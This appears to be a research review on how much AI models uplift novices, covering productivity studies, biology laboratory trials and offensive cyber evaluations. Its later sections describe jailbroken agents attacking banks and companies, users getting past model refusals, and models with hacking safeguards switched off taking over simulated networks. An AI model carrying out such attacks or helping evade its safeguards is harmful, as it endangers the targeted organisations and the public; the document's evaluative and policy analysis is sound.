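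Of the 15 participants who trained a system, 11 had made this mistake. Only two experts and no novices noticed it in their own work. Novices' work was still more complete on average than experts'. Two designers produced everything the task required but didn't realise afterwards that the key data were missing and couldn't explain how their system worked. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and the experts who understood least had left most of the work to the agent.

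People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in the result, but their work was no better. The study shows how a basic error can remain in work that looks finished, but with 20 participants and no group working without AI, it can't show that AI made anyone's work worse.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing what they want. Non-coders, novices and professionals had broadly similar opinions of the code's quality but checked it in different ways.

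Anthropic's data cover far more people. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026, and had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time. The rate was 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

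A person's profession made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. A person who understands the problem can apparently get by without knowing much about programming. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted repeated corrections of the user as a sign of a novice. A session that goes badly could therefore make a competent person look like a novice, which would exaggerate the value of expertise.

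### What people keep when the AI is gone

A provider achieves less by closing an account if the user has learned from the model how to do the work, because the user keeps that knowledge. A user who only delegated the work loses most of the ability to do it.

Right after the main task, Cruces and colleagues asked all participants about the same business problem without letting them use AI. In the lower-education group, those who had used AI in the main task scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, down from 1.242 in the main task. Earlier AI use made no clear difference in the higher-education group, and the gap between the two education groups reappeared.

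People who asked the assistant for a lot of help and also spent a long time on the task scored 0.732 standard deviations above those who did neither. Those who asked for a lot of help but spent little time scored only 0.065 above. Diligent people may remember more anyway, so this doesn't prove that extra time would help everyone. The questions also came just a few minutes later and were about the same café or shop. A new business problem would have been a tougher test of learning.

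Longer tests of learning have produced conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

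In both single trials, people who used AI to understand the material did better afterwards than those who had it produce the answer. Participants chose how to use it, so part of the gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

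### Whether users improve with practice

If using AI well is a skill, novices might catch up by using it more. In March 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations from one week in February, comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users attempted more valuable tasks. They were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their requests tended to require more education to understand. They were also less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the task alone.

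Experienced users also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points. They might bring tasks that Claude is better at, so Anthropic compared people within narrow groups of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of particular companies. This reduced the difference to about 3 points, or about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

These adjustments make it unlikely that the choice of tasks explains the whole difference, but they do much less to rule out differences between the people themselves. Early users may have been more technically skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have quit. Suppose half of all new users succeed 50% of the time, the other half succeed 70% of the time, and nobody improves. New users will average 60%. If half of the weaker group quits within six months, the remaining users will average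 63.3%, more than 3 points above new users.

Anthropic acknowledges both problems and presents learning by doing as one possible explanation. To separate it from the others, the company would need to follow the same people from the day they signed up and account for those who left. A better measure of success would also help. Claude judged from the transcript whether each conversation had succeeded, and experienced users may state more clearly what they wanted and whether they got it. Practice probably helps somewhat, but even if it accounted for all 4 points, that would be a modest gain from six months or more of use.

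### When the gap narrows and when it widens

AI narrows gaps most when the model can do most of the job from material the user already has and a layperson can recognise a good result, as with the Argentine email and the outlines at IG. Gaps tend to persist or grow when success depends on the user supplying context or judging advice whose results appear only much later. That may be why the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs did badly, since a shop owner may not discover that a plausible plan is unsuitable until they have spent their money on it.

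A little relevant knowledge seems to help a lot. IG's marketers matched its writers, and in Anthropic's coding data most of the benefit of expertise appeared between the novice and intermediate levels. AI may therefore do more to bring competent people up to expert level than to make complete beginners competent. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI evens out differences in skill when time is short but favours experts when they have time to work with it.

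Better models should make more tasks possible for beginners, though people may not get the full benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models for tasks in their own fields. AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The quality of the models' unaided work improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of the work people did with the models' help did not. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work seemed good enough.

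Those participants used a simple chat window, and AI helped them much less with tasks that required several steps in other software. Agents can now carry out many of those steps. This should help people who don't know what to do next, but it also gives them more finished work they may be unable to check.

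## What AI does for novices in biology

On written questions about laboratory work, the best AI models outscore most specialists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialities. Two large studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps novices. In one, novices with AI did several times better on computer-based tasks than novices without it. In the other, which took place in a real laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it.

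### Biology on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with or without AI. The AI users could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers.

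Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The adjusted success rate was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.5. The gain is large, though novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 94% figure for o3, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. These scores look low because a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement in a list. Someone who guesses at five statements gets them all right about 3% of the time, so the novices without AI did little better than chance.

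Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. A fairer comparison would also give the experts AI, since a malicious expert could use it too.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some novices evidently had a better answer available than the one they submitted. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

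AI made no clear difference in one long design exercise, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key paper beforehand, which suggests that much of AI's benefit in the other tasks came from finding the right information. This result is less reliable than the rest because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

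Refusals were rare elsewhere. In their written comments, 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly science and engineering undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours).

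The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had AI. The AI group could use all the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 at the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring how much they could help a novice than how much they would have helped an ordinary customer. Both groups received four hours of training in using AI.

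Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help, in person or online. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The warm-up task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they represent the main stages of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Active Site chose a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The fifth task was to measure how much RNA a sample contained. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was the number of people who completed all three core tasks.

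| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |

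The P value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed if AI made no difference. It was about 76% for the main outcome. None of the six P values was below the usual 5% threshold, although the one for growing cells came close.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the other group. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead six to five, so the order of the groups is almost no evidence of whether AI helped.

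The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a statistically significant result. If AI had doubled the success rate, the expected number would have been about ten, and the trial would probably have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at roughly 36%, and of detecting a tripling at 73%. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having considerably lowered a novice's chances of success or having more than doubled them.

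A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which 153 people would have been more than enough.

The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect, which many specialists had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and seem to have underestimated how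 hard their work is for a beginner.

### Progress short of finishing

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. On a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

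The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group had more people reach each step, except the last step of assembling DNA. In a second Bayesian model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

These results point the same way, but the count of 21 out of 22 overstates the strength of the evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. The count is closer to four pieces of evidence than to 22. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, though still a good reason to run another trial.

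AI's benefit was clearest in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and made a median of three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). Speed could matter more outside the trial, because someone working alone has no eight-week deadline and could continue from the point they had reached with AI.

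### Smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older model than those in the Active Site trial, and five had only the internet.

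Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without, although the paper gives the total without AI as three. Experts helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

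The pilot is more useful for what the observers saw. In an earlier version, ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but o1's answers were so long that they slowed people down. Unlike an expert, a beginner can't skip most of such an answer, because they can't tell which parts matter.

Developers also run trials, mostly of written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some had a version of Claude without safeguards.

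Anthropic ran two further trials for the 2026 system card, or safety report, of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants wrote a virology protocol in one and a plan in a catastrophic scenario in the other. *Section 2*, part of an outside guide to the system card, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. The older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than Opus 4.6, so differences of this size may partly be noise. In the catastrophic scenario, according to *CB Threat Models* from the same guide, no participant's plan was both much improved by the model and credible enough to carry out.

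These trials can identify a bad plan without anyone doing dangerous work, but they don't test whether someone could carry out a good one. Comparing two models measures how much one improves on the other, not how much either adds to what people can do with the internet alone.

### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

Zhang's participants and Active Site's used nearly the same models, so better AI can't explain why Zhang's did better on screen than Active Site's did in the laboratory. The tasks were different. A written test gives novices a precise question, usually in an expert's words, and ends when they submit an answer. In a laboratory, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. They then have to carry out the advice with little practice at the techniques, wait days for the result, and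 start again if it fails.

Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although a photograph could have replaced a description they didn't know how to write. Heavy AI users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

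But lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, even though that task begins with planning on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans investigated this task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Another 27 used the wrong materials, and four more used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choice of materials, which made the difficulty seem to lie in the laboratory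 work, since only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

The models had often given incorrect advice. Better advice would not have made all 31 people with the wrong plan succeed, because some would surely have failed in the laboratory anyway. But if they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, roughly doubling the total from 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

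Recovering from failure may remain difficult even for strong models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what the researchers should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what each laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice probably couldn't supply the kind of hint that an experienced biologist might give without thinking.

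Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that trained scientists, too, get less help from AI in the laboratory, though they use it heavily.

### What has changed since mid-2025

Both large studies used models that are now several generations old. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 27.7% for novices using AI in Zhang's study and 22% for experts. Such scores are becoming a weaker guide to how well novices do with AI, because a model that already beats nearly every expert can improve further without becoming easier for a beginner to use.

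According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants. They also handle badly written questions better, which matters a great deal to people who don't know the right terms. Developers have also begun to test models on messy laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because earlier tests relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers.

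A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would therefore probably find more uplift, though it is hard to say how much. After seeing the first results, Parry's forecasters predicted a success rate of only 7% with AI in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They had badly overestimated the first trial's results and may now be overcorrecting. If better advice alone doubled the number of people who assembled the DNA, 7% would look too low.

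### Novices or people with some training

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials of novices test the wrong people. Trained biologists can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and do the laboratory work, so better models should help them first. If policymakers wait for complete beginners to succeed before acting, people with partial training may already have had dangerous help for years.

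Past cases give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and news offices. Aum's biological attacks failed despite its money and trained members, which suggests that a few specific problems can hold up a capable group. Help with troubleshooting could matter more to such a group than to someone with no laboratory experience.

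The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 200 million adults, 100,000 of whom have a doctorate in a relevant field, and one adult in two million wants to cause mass death. On average, about 100 of these people would lack such a doctorate and 0.05 would have one. Under these assumptions, experts pose the greater danger only if each is more than about 2,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

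That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If an expert has a 10% chance of success, a novice's chance would have to be below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The 5–7% success rates in the Active Site trial can't be used to estimate a novice's chance, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It is also not safe to assume that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups.

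People with a science degree but little specialised experience fall between the two. If the same imaginary country has four million of them, two would have the intention. They far outnumber the experts and are much better prepared than most novices. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main biological thresholds concern roughly this group, which seems sensible. Most of Active Site's participants were studying science or engineering, so the trial is a better guide to the lower end of this group than to the general public.

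There is no comparable laboratory trial of experts. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so a small trial can reveal more.

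### Safeguards before proof

Developers have added safeguards without waiting for a trial to show serious uplift. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds who tried to develop them. Opus 4 was one of the models in the Active Site trial a month later. The trial's null result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, since the trial couldn't rule out a doubling either.

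In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Anthropic did, arguing that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The laboratory evidence doesn't support that claim for novices, but it doesn't settle what a trained and determined person could do.

The case for acting early depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or accidentally, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the Active Site results. It was 0.7% on the condition that a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to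 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths that year. These are guesses by people who misjudged the Active Site trial, but even far fewer expected deaths could justify some inconvenience to users.

Large trials are also slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers released four new frontier models during it. Classifiers take months to build as well. Righetti therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and that independent researchers run large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still accurate.

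Righetti also expects early use to make safeguards hinder legitimate biologists less, since developers can learn from customers which harmless questions their systems reject. Anthropic now applies different standards to different users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of the same model, with additional biology safeguards on Fable, the form for general use. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic limits the newer Mythos model to vetted organisations because of its ability in biology and cybersecurity.

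Righetti's timetable would leave about six months between trials, during which a model might turn out to be more dangerous than expected. He considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible with open weights.

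## What AI does for unskilled people in hacking

A person can break into a computer network entirely from a keyboard, and an AI agent can do the same work by running commands and other software itself. In Active Site's laboratory trial, beginners had to turn a model's advice into careful manual work and often wait days to learn whether it had succeeded. In hacking, the agent can act on its own advice. An attempt may take only minutes and usually gives a clear result, such as a file opening or failing to open. If it fails, the agent can read the error and try again, even if the user doesn't understand what went wrong.

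Attackers with a low success rate can still succeed by trying many targets if each attempt takes little effort. If an attack on any one organisation works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 organisations has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. A similar share of Active Site's AI group, about 5%, finished the core tasks, but each of them needed weeks in a laboratory. Repeated attempts mainly help criminals who don't care whom they attack, since someone who wants to rob one particular bank can't switch to an easier victim.

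A hacker using an AI agent still has to find a model that will cooperate, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest.

### Experiments with beginners

Few experiments have compared beginners with and without AI, and the largest one tested AI models that are now well out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted security challenges, including three complete attacks on practice systems. Half could use AI models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

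AI made little clear difference to how many people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, novices with AI succeeded 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, compared with 5 points for technical participants. If half the participants were novices, about 39 had AI and 39 did not, so 18 points is a difference of about seven people. That difference could be due to chance, but it would be a large effect if real. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

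Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Half of the AI users had requests refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, so RAND's trial was probably closer to an ordinary customer's experience.

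Results from hacking competitions suggest that AI can widen the gap between beginners and experts. In these "capture the flag" events, players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, that proves they got in. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The organiser, Hack The Box, did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the less skilled teams that used agents may have differed from those that didn't in other ways.

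*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts at an in-person contest gave the AI richer technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a student with no hacking experience who used an agent to attempt benchmarks from a national competition. Their study covers only one person, but there is little other evidence.

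Newer agents may need much less help from the user. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running two models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours and usually failed the harder challenges. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program froze.

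Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That seems likely, but they ran the test themselves and already knew the challenges. In one case, a model also saved time by using progress another model had left on the target system. A trial of real novices with a current agent would settle the matter and would probably show far more uplift on the harder attacks than RAND's first trial did.

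### What agents can do alone

Capability tests measure how far a model gets by itself, without a novice involved. The results set a rough minimum for what a user could achieve by giving the model a goal and not intervening.

AISI estimates the length of security tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that a model can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold increase each year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit with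 these tasks.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over in many steps. The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

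| AISI's report, 2026 | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | 3 of 10 |
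| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). All 12 runs succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be a very large change since April.

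Nobody helped the model during these runs, so once an attack like this is under way, an unskilled operator should do about as well as a skilled one. Starting one is harder. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, which an ordinary OpenAI customer can't do. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the earlier ranges, the model began with access to the network and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

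The results therefore suggest that a beginner with a copy of such a model without safeguards could take over a poorly monitored network, but they don't show how many beginners could get one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### Claude Mythos Preview

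Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a leap both in finding flaws and in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

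Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each of these skills. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who judged the two models equally good were often relying on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. The improvement in writing exploits therefore seems real, although its size is uncertain.

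The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with almost any good tool. Epoch AI also cites a startup, AISLE, which says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only modest evidence against Anthropic's claim.

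Companies that used Mythos Preview disagreed about how much it added. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found, but curl may simply have had few flaws left. The model's clearest advantages in this kind of work were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws were serious, both of which save experts time.

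For unskilled people, an AI agent's more important skill is probably writing exploits. Sperisen and colleagues point out that amateurs used to depend on programs written by better hackers, even to attack publicly known flaws. An agent can now write such programs on demand.

But amateurs may not need Mythos for this. The public models in RAND's second test did it in April, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, as a notable jump in February. A publicly known flaw is enough to attack an organisation that hasn't updated its software for a year. Mythos Preview matters more against organisations that keep their software up to date, which beginners could rarely attack before.

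There is little sign so far of criminals using Mythos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no malicious hacking with Mythos or with Fable, the related models for general use. The hacking cases it describes all involved weaker models.

### Offenders with little skill

In 2025, the strongest evidence of low skill came from people who couldn't do the work without AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers a seller of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the seller appeared to depend on AI to develop the ransomware, and sold packages to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic's report also covers North Korean workers who could not write basic code or communicate professionally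 in English, but who used Claude to pass interviews at technology companies and keep the jobs. This was employment fraud rather than hacking, but it shows how much technical work AI could help unskilled people do. Anthropic found these cases by investigating how people used its own models.

Another 2025 case did more obvious damage but provides less evidence about skill. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes an extortion campaign that used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Anthropic presented it mainly as an example of scale.

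By late 2026, an amateur could leave nearly all the technical work to an agent. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* summarises an investigation by the security firm SOCRadar. A man typed 1,801 prompts in plain, misspelled French, and the agent wrote and ran the programs. In nine days, it attacked more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls. Investigators found him because he had left a server open to the internet with all his prompts and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on it. The prompts are unusually good evidence of his low skill because they show what he contributed himself. They also show persistence, since he typed about 200 a day.

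Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports a similar case from June, in which a beginner used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to breach 14 companies but left serious flaws in his own work.

Other cases that look like beginners' work are weaker evidence. A 15-year-old in Japan allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on the entertainment company Bandai Namco Filmworks. The attack deleted 46,812 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026), and the teenager faces charges of obstructing business. But teenagers were breaking into companies before chatbots existed, so the suspect's age is little evidence of a lack of skill.

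In October, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people over thefts of 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations. The alleged leader had studied art and sport and said he had learned hacking from YouTube and blogs, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. But he had also carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, and the Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he learned his skills there.

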